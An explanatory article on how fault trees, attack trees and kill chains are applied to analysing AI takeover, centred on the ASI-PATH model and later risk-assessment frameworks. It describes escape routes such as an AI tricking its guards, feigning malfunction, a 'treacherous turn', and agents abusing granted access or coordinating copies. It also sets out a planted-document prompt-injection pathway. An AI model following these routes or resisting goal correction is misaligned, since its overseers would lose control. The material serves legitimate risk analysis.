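# Attack trees, kill chains and fault trees applied to AI takeover analysis

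## What are fault trees, attack trees and kill chains?

Fault trees, attack trees and kill chains are ways of breaking an unwanted outcome into smaller events that people can study, measure or block. Fault trees come from reliability engineering, attack trees from computer security and kill chains from military targeting. Researchers have since applied all three to artificial intelligence, particularly to the possibility that an AI system might take control from humans.

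A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. It comes in degrees, and AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems hold decisive power against human wishes. There is no record of past takeovers from which to estimate the likelihood of one, so analysts break a takeover into parts, some of which they can test, such as whether a system can copy itself to an outside computer and whether anyone would notice. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw inspiration from the nuclear industry of the 1970s, where engineers split a catastrophe into observable sub-events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole.

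### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event, the top event, back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. The analyst writes the top event at the root, puts its immediate causes underneath, and repeats this for each cause until reaching basic events, which need no further explanation or for which failure data exist. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate needs at least one of them. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a brochure for managers and designers, gives a rule for choosing between the gates. If an event would cause the one above it by itself, it goes under an OR gate. If not, the analyst works out which events together are necessary and sufficient, and joins those with an AND gate.

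H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the US Air Force around 1961, according to Ericson (1999); Boeing's brochure puts the start in 1962. They applied it to the launch control system of the Minuteman, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from 1963, extended the work to a whole version of the weapon, with a launch that nobody had ordered as its main top event. The plan divides such a launch into three branches. In the first, a fault in the command equipment might start the launch sequence, which nothing could then reverse. In the second, random failures might set off the launch events one by one, without the sequence. In the third, a fault might enter the sequence halfway, after random failures had already completed the steps it skipped. Each contractor drew the trees for its own equipment,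 and one integrating contractor joined them up.

Under the plan's ground rules, which later users inherited, analysts were to assume that failures occur "in a random manner", and that makers had connected the system properly and crews operated it properly. These assumptions therefore exclude sabotage. Boeing's later brochure did tell analysts to include human error, "both deliberate and inadvertent", but it treats a crew's behaviour as another quantity to measure, preferably in a flight simulator.

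Nuclear engineers took up the method next. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, directed the three-year, $3 million project. They had to find the sequences of malfunctions that could lead to a meltdown, an accident that had never happened. According to the NRC's own history, the team greatly improved the method, but thin data made the calculations uncertain, and the executive summary hid this by presenting its very low accident probabilities with too much confidence. Critics attacked the numbers, and the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. It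 later disavowed the executive summary, which the NRC now describes as "a public humiliation".

The reviewers nonetheless recommended that the NRC use fault and event trees more widely. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) followed, growing out of a course for more than 200 NRC staff and contractors. David Haasl, who co-wrote it, had recognised the value of the technique at Boeing in 1963. By 1981, the accident at Three Mile Island two years earlier had persuaded the nuclear industry to adopt this kind of analysis. NASA took longer. Early in the Apollo project, the calculated probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was so low that it put the agency off numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the Challenger shuttle in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's own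 version of the manual, recounts this in its foreword.

Both handbooks discuss at length what a fault tree leaves out. Vesely and colleagues ask the analyst to choose an external boundary, which sets how much the analysis covers, and a limit of resolution, which sets how finely it divides the system. In their telephone example, the boundary can stay close to the instrument if the problem is a bell too quiet to hear from the next room, but it must include the cables outside if the problem is static on the line. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree does not model every way a system can fail, only the faults that lead to its particular top event and that the analyst judges realistic.

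### From gates to probabilities

A fault tree is useful without any numbers, but its structure makes it easy to add them. The analyst gives each basic event a probability and carries the values up through the gates. Suppose the events below a gate are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another, and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Then:

- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
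- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula starts from the chance that the event above the gate doesn't happen. This requires that none of the events below it happen, so one multiplies the chances that each one doesn't happen and subtracts the product from one. If two smoke alarms each have a 10 percent chance of being broken, the chance that both are broken is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

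For rare events, most analysts add the probabilities instead of using the OR formula. In the alarm example, this gives 20 percent. The sum is never too low, and Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate enough when the probabilities are below about 0.1. The AND formula can be much less accurate. If one cause can make several supposedly separate safeguards fail together (a common-cause failure), the true probability can be far higher than the product.

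Analysts usually go from the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. Each set's probability is the product of its events' probabilities, and the sum over all the sets approximates the probability of the top event. Trees that look quite different can have the same minimal cut sets, so the list of sets summarizes an analysis better than the drawing does. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention trees with more than a million cut sets, where the software discards any whose probability falls below a cutoff such as one in a trillion.

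### A worked example: the pressure tank

In the standard teaching example, which both handbooks use, a pump fills a pressure tank in 60 seconds. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a start switch, S1. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens and releases a relay, K2, which cuts the power to the pump. As a backup in case the pressure switch sticks, a timer relay releases another relay, K1, after the power has been on for 60 seconds without a break, and K1 cuts the power to the control circuit. The top event is the rupture of the tank after pumping has begun, and the example assumes that the tank always bursts if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds.

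Now work backwards. The tank ruptures if the tank itself is defective (T) or if the pump runs too long. The pump runs too long if K2 sticks closed or if current keeps flowing to K2's coil. Current keeps flowing only if the pressure switch fails to open (S) and the backup fails as well. The backup fails if the timer relay sticks (R), if K1 sticks, or if the start switch S1 sticks, since current can then bypass K1. On one line:

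Rupture = T or K2 or [S and (R or K1 or S1)]

Multiplying out the bracket gives five minimal cut sets. For illustration, Stamatelatos and colleagues assume a failure probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) for both the pressure switch and the timer relay, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for each of K1, K2 and S1, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tank.

| Minimal cut set | What fails | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
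| K2 | Relay K2 alone | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| T | The tank alone | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| S, R | Pressure switch and timer relay | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | under 0.1% |
| S, K1 | Pressure switch and relay K1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |
| S, S1 | Pressure switch and start switch | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |

The five probabilities add up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one rupture in 29,000. (The NASA handbook prints 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, apparently a slip, since its own percentages fit the larger figure.)

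Each component's contribution is probably more interesting than the total. The pressure switch and the timer relay are each more than three times as likely to fail as K2, yet they contribute almost nothing, because the pressure switch does harm only when part of the backup fails too. A timer ten times as reliable would lower the total by about 0.03 percent. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend replacing K2 with a pair of relays, which would lower the total by a factor of about seven, provided that both relays had to fail and that they failed independently. They also report a similar imbalance in past analyses of real systems, where fewer than 20 percent of the contributors generally accounted for most of the probability of failure.

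The source also points out a design flaw that recalculating the risk would not reveal. The backup timer monitors the controls rather than the pressure that bursts the tank, so the obvious improvement is replacing it with a relief valve. The source reports that the most common mistake students make when drawing this tree in workshops is to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which leaves out K2 and 86 percent of the risk.

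The order in which the pressure switch and the timer fail doesn't matter in this tree, but in some systems order does matter. For example, a changeover switch that breaks after bringing in the spare generator does no harm, but if it breaks before then, the building is left without power. Dynamic fault trees have special gates for failures whose order matters, but the mathematical model behind them grows exponentially with the number of components.

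### Event trees and bow-ties

In an event tree, the analyst works forwards from something that has already gone wrong, the initiating event, through each safeguard in turn, with one branch for success and one for failure. If a coolant pipe breaks in a reactor, for example, the emergency cooling either starts or does not, and the containment building either holds or does not, so there are four possible paths. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment then fails one time in 10. The worst path, in which both safeguards fail, then occurs about once in a million years. An analyst can combine the two kinds of tree by using a fault tree to calculate the probability that the emergency cooling fails and an event tree to trace what follows if it does.

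A bow-tie joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event, with the causes on the left and the consequences on the right. Analysts mark barriers on both sides. These are safeguards meant to stop a path to the central event or limit its consequences. If the central event is a fire in a chemical store, the rule against smoking goes on the left and the sprinklers go on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting several tools to AI, including bow-ties, fault trees, event trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions instead of component failures.

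These methods can all describe harm that nobody intends. Touzet and colleagues use the term threat modelling for the special case in which the path from hazard to harm includes an adversary who intends the harm. Computer security has always had to deal with that case, and the field developed its own kind of tree for it, the attack tree.

### Attack trees

An attack tree has an attacker's goal at its root, and its branches are the ways to reach that goal. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the idea, and his *Attack Trees* (1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or get someone to install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, the attacker must find it written down or get it from the owner, for example by bribery or eavesdropping. Most of these are alternatives, so they form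 OR nodes. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker has to be listening and the owner has to say the combination aloud.

The analyst then gives every leaf a value and passes the values up the tree. In the simplest version, each leaf is either possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's sample tree, two attacks are possible by this test, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its children, while an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose among the branches. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the defender can disregard attacks that cost more than that. Leaves can carry several values at once, so the analyst can also look for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, or the one most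 likely to succeed.

Which branches deserve attention depends on who is attacking. Schneier writes that someone worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks by people willing to go to jail, while someone worried about bored graduate students can usually leave out bribery and blackmail.

His larger example concerns PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users argued at length about how long their encryption keys should be. In an attack tree whose goal is to read an encrypted message, breaking the encryption is one of the least promising routes. Recording the victim's keystrokes or tampering with the program on the victim's hard drive is much easier, and a longer key protects against neither. The finished tree can serve as a branch of a bigger one, so someone analysing a whole computer network needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree.

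Schneier offers little method for finding the attacks. The analyst lists every attack they can think of, gives the tree to a colleague to add more, and repeats this for months if necessary. Schneier concedes that the analyst could still miss one.

Schneier applied for a patent on the idea in December 1996, before the article appeared. In *Attack Tree Origins*, the software company Amenaza points to a paper he wrote with Chris Salter and Jim Wallner of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and O. Sami Saydjari of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That paper drew on a working group that the NSA had sponsored, and Amenaza infers that American intelligence had been studying attack trees for some time. This is plausible, but it is a vendor's inference. Edward Amoroso had also written about similar diagrams called threat trees. The anonymous web page *Attack tree* (2008) mentions his work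 but doesn't explain how threat trees led to attack trees.

### Kill chains

A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages an attacker must complete, and defenders use it to decide where to interrupt the attack. The term comes from the armed forces, which used it to describe their own attacks. The US version has six steps: find something to attack, fix its position, track it if it moves, target it by selecting a weapon and obtaining approval, engage it, and assess the result. The steps depend on one another, so even a crew with good missiles cannot strike a moving truck it has lost track of.

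Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took this way of thinking over for the defence of computer networks. The three worked at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. They objected that conventional tools such as anti-virus software concentrate on vulnerabilities, and that traditional incident response presupposes an intrusion that has already succeeded. Neither was enough against what they describe as advanced persistent threats, well-funded and trained adversaries who run intrusion campaigns for years. Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?* lists the seven stages of their model, which later became known as the Cyber Kill Chain:

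1. Reconnaissance: the intruder selects a target and looks for weaknesses.
2. Weaponization: the intruder prepares malicious software to suit them.
3. Delivery: the software reaches the target, for example as an e-mail attachment.
4. Exploitation: the software uses a weakness to run on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: it establishes itself there so that the intruder can return.
6. Command and control: the intruder directs it from outside.
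7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals, alters or destroys what the attack was for.

Defenders have an opportunity to act at each stage. MITRE (2012), an American non-profit research organisation, suggests searching open sources for signs of an intended intrusion at the reconnaissance stage. Once exploitation has occurred, it suggests detecting and responding to the intrusion and protecting the most important assets. It also advises analysts to review the entire chain after an attack for indicators that might expose the next one. Not every intrusion fits the list neatly. Packt observes that many attackers pick their targets opportunistically, which means that little reconnaissance takes place.

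In fault tree terms, a kill chain is roughly an AND gate whose inputs must occur in a fixed sequence. It has no OR gates, so it describes one kind of attack in some detail and leaves out the alternatives.

MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders have done, fills some of that gap. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given point, such as initial access, and a technique is a way of getting it, such as phishing. The catalogue prescribes no order, and an intruder can skip a tactic, return to it, or pursue two together. An analyst who wants a chain has to assemble it from the entries that fit the case. Jackson and colleagues value ATT&CK and similar frameworks for their insight into real kill chains. They add that security specialists designed these frameworks with human attackers in mind, whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and that the frameworks do not account for AI systems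 as autonomous attackers.

### The tools side by side

Analysts often combine these tools, for example by using ATT&CK techniques as the leaves of an attack tree. The table describes each in its ordinary form.

| Tool | Starting point | Direction of reasoning | Does order matter? | Does the analyst assume an opponent? | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted top event | Backwards, to causes | No, except in dynamic versions | No | Minimal cut sets; probability of the top event |
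| Event tree | An initiating event | Forwards, to consequences | Yes, safeguards act in sequence | No | Possible outcomes with their frequencies |
| Bow-tie | One central event | Both ways | Mainly on the consequence side | Not usually | A map of barriers before and after the event |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | Backwards, to ways of reaching it | Not usually | Yes | Feasible attacks; the cheapest or likeliest one |
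| Kill chain | The attacker's first stage | Forwards, stage by stage | Yes | Yes | Points at which to detect or interrupt the attack |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Observed intrusions | None; it is a catalogue | No | Yes | A shared list of tactics and techniques |

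## What do fault trees of an AI takeover contain?

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) contains a fault tree of an AI taking control from humanity. Barrett and Baum, who both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called their model ASI-PATH and first published it online in 2016. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

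Barrett and Baum had no failure records to consult, so they built the tree from published arguments about how an ASI might come about, especially those in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They didn't assign probabilities because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research.

### The top event and its six conditions

The top event of ASI-PATH is a global catastrophe, such as human extinction. The catastrophe occurs only if an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and then acts unsafely. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

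The takeover is therefore only half of the tree. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks it is would have to make the decisive strategic advantage the top event and drop the other half of the tree. This could only raise the probability of catastrophe, since fewer things would have to go wrong.

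Each half has three conditions under an AND gate, so the catastrophe requires all six.

| Condition | Half of the tree | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Gaining control | Physical limits and human ability |
| Humans create a seed AI | Gaining control | The human process of building AI |
| Containment fails | Gaining control | Both the developers and the AI |
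| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Acting unsafely | The human process of building AI |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Acting unsafely | The AI itself |
| Nothing deters the AI | Acting unsafely | The AI and whoever might oppose it |

A seed AI is a system that can improve its own software or hardware to produce a more capable successor, which then does the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the resulting series of increasingly intelligent systems is called a takeoff.

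In the pressure tank example, one stuck relay could burst the tank. ASI-PATH has no such single point of failure, because every minimal cut set includes at least one event for each of the six conditions. But some of these conditions may hold whatever anyone does. Bostrom argues, for example, that nothing could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, protection depends on preventing one of the other five conditions.

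### The routes beneath the conditions

Most of the detail lies under the creation of a seed AI, the failure of containment, and the failure of human attempts to make its goals safe.

Any kind of seed AI would be enough, so the tree shows alternative routes to creating one. One main branch covers AI of a new design. Such an AI might have human-level general intelligence, perhaps arising from a network of simpler AIs, or be worse than humans at most things but good at coding and AI research, or imitate part of the human brain. The other main branch is whole brain emulation, a complete copy of a human brain in software. It needs an AND gate because someone would have to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model. Preventing any one of these steps would block brain emulation, whereas blocking new designs would require preventing every alternative.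 The tree also has a box for "other" seed AI, and similar boxes elsewhere. These make it formally complete, but they don't describe any route that someone could test or block.

Containment means any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It may limit the takeoff or restrict the finished ASI. A takeoff can be hard (too fast for humans to intervene) or soft (slow enough that they can). In either case, the AI might use more hardware, develop faster hardware or write better software, which makes six routes. Containment of the finished ASI can fail because its developers never restrict it, perhaps because they want it to win. The ASI can also escape, for example by tricking its guards or by pretending to malfunction so that someone switches off the restrictions.

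Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about one gate in this part of the paper, and the choice of gate can greatly change the result. They first write that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail *or* the containment of the ASI fails, but then restate this as the AI taking off *and* the resulting ASI going uncontained. Only the AND version makes sense for two safeguards that act one after the other. If each safeguard had a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the other, containment would fail 25 percent of the time with an AND gate and 75 percent with an OR gate.

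Barrett and Baum had the least confidence in the part about safe goals, and drew it in two ways. One version sorts attempts to give the AI safe goals by approach. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof before launch, for example that the AI's goals would stay the same as it improved itself. Others wanted trainers to reward and punish the AI during a soft takeoff, somewhat as parents raise children. A third box covers any other approach. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so there are 30 boxes at the bottom (3 × 5 × 2).

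In the other version, Barrett and Baum sorted the attempts by safety measure. Before launch, developers could give the AI safe goals, make its goals stable, make it open to training during takeoff, or do something else. They could also take measures during takeoff. Nobody knew whether one measure would be enough or all were necessary, so Barrett and Baum labelled two gates "AND/OR?".

A fault tree combines failures, so its gates are easy to read backwards. With an AND gate, any one of the measures is enough to keep the AI safe, while an OR gate requires all of them to work. If four measures each have an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of an unsafe AI is about 6 percent with an AND gate and 94 percent with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each combination of gates. This is a fair way to record the uncertainty, but an average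 of 6 and 94 percent is not very useful. Working out which gate is correct would probably help more than refining any of the probabilities beneath it.

### Interventions

A fault tree contains events and gates but not decisions, so Barrett and Baum attached an influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision to the events whose probability it could change. They included five interventions in the diagram.

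| Intervention | Events it could influence | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards for ASI research | Each type of seed AI project; the creation of an ASI without containment | A board might not know of secret projects or have authority over foreign ones |
| Encouraging safety research | The 30 ways in which attempts at safe goals can fail | Funders must know which research lowers the risk |
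| Enhancing human capabilities | The three soft-takeoff routes | Enhanced humans might build an unsafe ASI |
| Confinement, through restrictions in the AI's own hardware or software | Escape from containment | An ASI may find a way out that the designers did not foresee |
| Enforcement, in which other AIs hold the ASI back | Escape from containment | The other AIs must be able and motivated to do it |

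The arrows lead to individual boxes at the bottom of the tree, since an intervention may work well on one route and badly on another. A review board might have more influence over brain-like AI, which could require a large dedicated project, than over an AI that emerges from the internet. No arrow leads to deterrence or to the AI making its own goals safe. Barrett and Baum describe their selection as illustrative, but it reflects that people have the most influence over what they build and how they restrict it.

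### Locating a disagreement between two experts

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) put numbers on the six conditions to find out where Bostrom differed from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book in print. Three of their disagreements each corresponded to a condition in the tree.

On containment, Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to take over, so humans would learn its real values too late. Goertzel thinks an AI would give itself away before then, because keeping up lies soon becomes very complicated. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".

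On human attempts to make an AI's goals safe, Bostrom holds that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to give an AI than anything like human values. Goertzel discusses the weaker claim that human values are harder for an AI to learn than most other concepts, but perhaps still learnable.

Bostrom argues that an AI would try to keep its goals rather than correct them, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve the original ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he concedes these could permit things we would find abhorrent.

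| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom | Weight given to Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Human attempts to make goals safe fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All these numbers come from Baum and colleagues. The probabilities are their reading of what Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments imply, and the weights are their own opinion of who is right. They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 for convenience and multiplied the probabilities in each column. The product is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51, for Bostrom and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, for Goertzel. Averaging each row with the weights before multiplying gives about 0.25, and equal weights give about 0.26.

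The exercise is better at showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree than at measuring the risk. Bostrom's answer is about five times Goertzel's. Human attempts at safe goals account for a factor of 2.25, the AI's own goals for 1.9, and containment for only 1.2. The treacherous turn therefore makes surprisingly little difference, partly because Baum and colleagues put the two containment values just 0.1 apart, reasoning that detecting an AI's deception is only one part of containing it. They also gave Goertzel's side nine-tenths of the weight, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people by lying. That argument is much less convincing now, but swapping the two weights would only raise the result from 0.25 to 0.29.

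Combining the two experts' columns into a single 0.25 also loses information. Baum and colleagues averaged each condition separately, which assumes that whether an expert is right about one condition has no bearing on whether they are right about the others. Averaging the two final answers with equal weights would give 0.31, compared with their 0.26. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, Barrett and Baum (2017) had warned that merging the views of experts with different basic assumptions hides those differences.

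Baum and colleagues thought 0.25 was probably too high, because a seed AI may never be created. They also thought some of the inputs might be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that other plausible views could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

They also used the tree to examine how strictly to confine an AI. Disconnecting it from the internet should make containment less likely to fail, but it might also cut the AI off from the human contact through which it could learn acceptable values, making an unsafe goal more likely. Bostrom favoured strict isolation, even for the scientists on the project, while Goertzel preferred an open project in which the AI dealt with many people. In the influence diagram of ASI-PATH, the arrow from confinement leads only to escape. Showing the trade-off would require a second arrow, to the failure of human attempts to give the AI safe goals,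 and the two conditions would then no longer be independent.

### What language-model agents would change

ASI-PATH predates today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. It also predates the agents built on them, which are models with tools that let them act, for example by running programs or browsing the web. A language model could go in the tree under human-level general intelligence or "other novel design", but the surrounding branches do not fit it very well.

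The main problem with applying ASI-PATH to language models is its assumption of a seed AI. Barrett and Baum deliberately restricted the tree to recursive self-improvement, and it follows one system from launch to takeoff. The simpler tree in their companion chapter also allows humans to build an ASI directly. A version for language models would need that route and a mixed one in which a developer's staff use their current models to help build the next. In that case there may be no single launch, just a series of releases, each with its own safeguards. Each generation affects the next, but an ordinary fault tree cannot contain a loop, so the analyst would have to repeat the branch for every generation or use a different kind of diagram.

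The containment branch would need even more work. In the tree, the ASI starts out either confined or unconfined, and a confined one may escape. Agents often need access to outside systems to be useful, so a redrawn branch would have to include an agent abusing access it was given. It would also have to cover many copies running at once and possibly cooperating. Barrett and Baum mention, when describing the specialist seed AI, that an AI with less than human general intelligence might still be very good at taking over networked systems, copying itself and coordinating the copies. ASI-PATH treats these abilities as a way to become superintelligent, but they might let agents escape containment without superintelligence.

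Among the branches for safe goals, training by reward and punishment resembles what AI companies now do, but mathematical proof is far from their practice and whole brain emulation plays no part in it. The overall logic is less dated, because a takeover still requires a dangerous AI to exist, get past its safeguards and have harmful goals.

Baum later considered language models in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024). He lists seven characteristics that an AI may need in order to take over, stresses that the list is uncertain, and recommends watching for systems that acquire them. He concludes that extreme measures might be unwarranted. That judgement is more than two years old, and he did not study in detail systems that use a language model as one component, which include much of what people mean by agents.

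### Pathways in place of gates

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that traditional fault trees are sufficient for AI. A neural network cannot be divided into components whose failure rates can be combined, as engineers do with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. It may also fail in ways the analyst left out of the tree. The paper compares the task of analysing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

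They begin by sorting the properties of a particular AI system, which they call aspects, into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as biochemistry. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it act, such as unrestricted internet access. Impact domains are where harm would occur, such as public institutions or people's health.

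Assessors imagine each aspect reaching its highest plausible level, one at a time, while everything else stays the same. They consider harm from competence, when the AI succeeds at something people do not want, and harm from incompetence, when it fails at something people want. They may also look for dangerous combinations. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system might together allow an attack that would not be possible with only two of them.

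Assessors trace pathways from the aspects to harm. In one example, an AI answers questions using a collection of documents, and an attacker plants one that contains hidden instructions. The AI retrieves it during an ordinary query, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can trace this pathway forwards, perhaps with an event tree, or backwards from the data breach with a fault tree, which is one of many techniques in the framework.

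Assessors then estimate each pathway's severity and likelihood in broad bands, with six levels for severity and nine for likelihood. The likelihood levels range from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. To find the likelihood, assessors can break a pathway into steps and multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that it is misused if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Because each probability is conditional on the steps before it, this is sounder than multiplying six estimates as if they were independent. A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

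A fault tree adds up the contributions of its cut sets, but Wisakanto and colleagues report only the highest risk level. They also use the highest estimate when team members still disagree after discussion. This is meant to keep a serious danger from disappearing in an average, but it also means that many moderate dangers do not accumulate. If ten independent pathways each have a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 percent. That would belong in the top likelihood band, though none of the ten would reach it separately. The accompanying workbook includes a table that counts the pathways in each band, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

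The framework covers far more than ASI-PATH, including accidents, misuse and damage that spreads through society, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept less depth in exchange. But it has no single top event, so it does not yield a probability of takeover. Its six default categories for reporting results range from critical infrastructure failure to governance breakdown but do not include takeover, which an assessor would have to add. Experts in risk assessment reviewed the method during its development, but the workbook was an early version still in its first user tests, so it was too soon to know whether two teams would place the same pathway in the same band.

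### One scenario at a time

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) simplifies further. It describes six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it involves one agent or several. It then presents a flowchart for each risk, leading from a hazard through an event to its consequences.

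For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin took this scenario from a work of fiction. He observes that arguments for a sudden takeover seldom describe the physical steps, because their proponents focus on preventing superintelligence or aligning it beforehand. He likewise places most of the safeguards early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research.

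Gradual loss of control begins with AIs that are good at many tasks, which most people would welcome. Companies and others adopt them widely, and people lose their jobs, can no longer afford basic necessities, and eventually lose their autonomy. This can happen without any one system intending it or even gaining much power. Chin compares it with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms, which had been spreading for years, reacted to one another and helped reduce the value of American shares by almost $1 trillion in under half an hour. Since the early steps are desirable, most of the safeguards have to come later, in how society uses AI and provides for people who lose their work.

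Chin's flowcharts are much easier to read than ASI-PATH, and a policymaker can see roughly where each safeguard would go. But Chin gives up most of what gates make possible. He assigns no probabilities, and each flowchart follows one scenario among many, so blocking a step stops that scenario but may not stop any others. In ASI-PATH, preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the top event. That guarantee covers only catastrophes in which an ASI first gains a decisive strategic advantage. ASI-PATH has no branch for Chin's gradual scenario, in which no AI ever has to gain one.

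## How does an attack tree show which capabilities a takeover needs?

Barrett and Baum's fault tree assumes a superintelligence, so it doesn't show how much less capable an AI could be and still take over. An attack tree is better suited to finding that minimum. The analyst estimates how capable an attacker must be to carry out each step of the takeover, then passes these estimates up through the gates, as Schneier did with the costs of opening a safe. The result is the lowest capability that would be enough for at least one complete route.

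### Passing values up the tree

Costs, such as those in Schneier's tree, add up under an AND gate, while an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest branch. Skill levels don't add up, because an attacker who can manage a hard step can also manage an easy one. An AND gate therefore takes the highest skill level below it, and an OR gate takes the lowest, because one branch is enough.

An analyst can check the skill rule by picking a level, say 3, marking every step that requires 3 or less as possible, and seeing whether the root is possible. The lowest level at which the root is possible is the skill the goal requires. Taking the highest value at AND gates and the lowest at OR gates gives the same number in one pass.

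Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, give the rules for these and several other quantities.

| Question about the attacker | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest cost? | Sum | Lowest |
| What is the shortest time? | Sum | Lowest |
| What is the lowest sufficient skill? | Highest | Lowest |
| Is special equipment necessary? | Yes, if any step requires it | Yes, if every branch requires it |
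| What is the best chance of success? | Product | Highest |
| What is the greatest damage? | Sum | Highest |

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) explain in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* that nobody can calculate "the costs" of a scenario without knowing whose costs they are and whether to look for the minimum, the maximum or the average. "How capable must an AI be to take over?" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean the capability level needed for at least one route or the level needed for all of them. Calculating the second would require taking the highest value at OR gates as well as at AND gates. The first is the relevant one for judging whether a system is dangerous.

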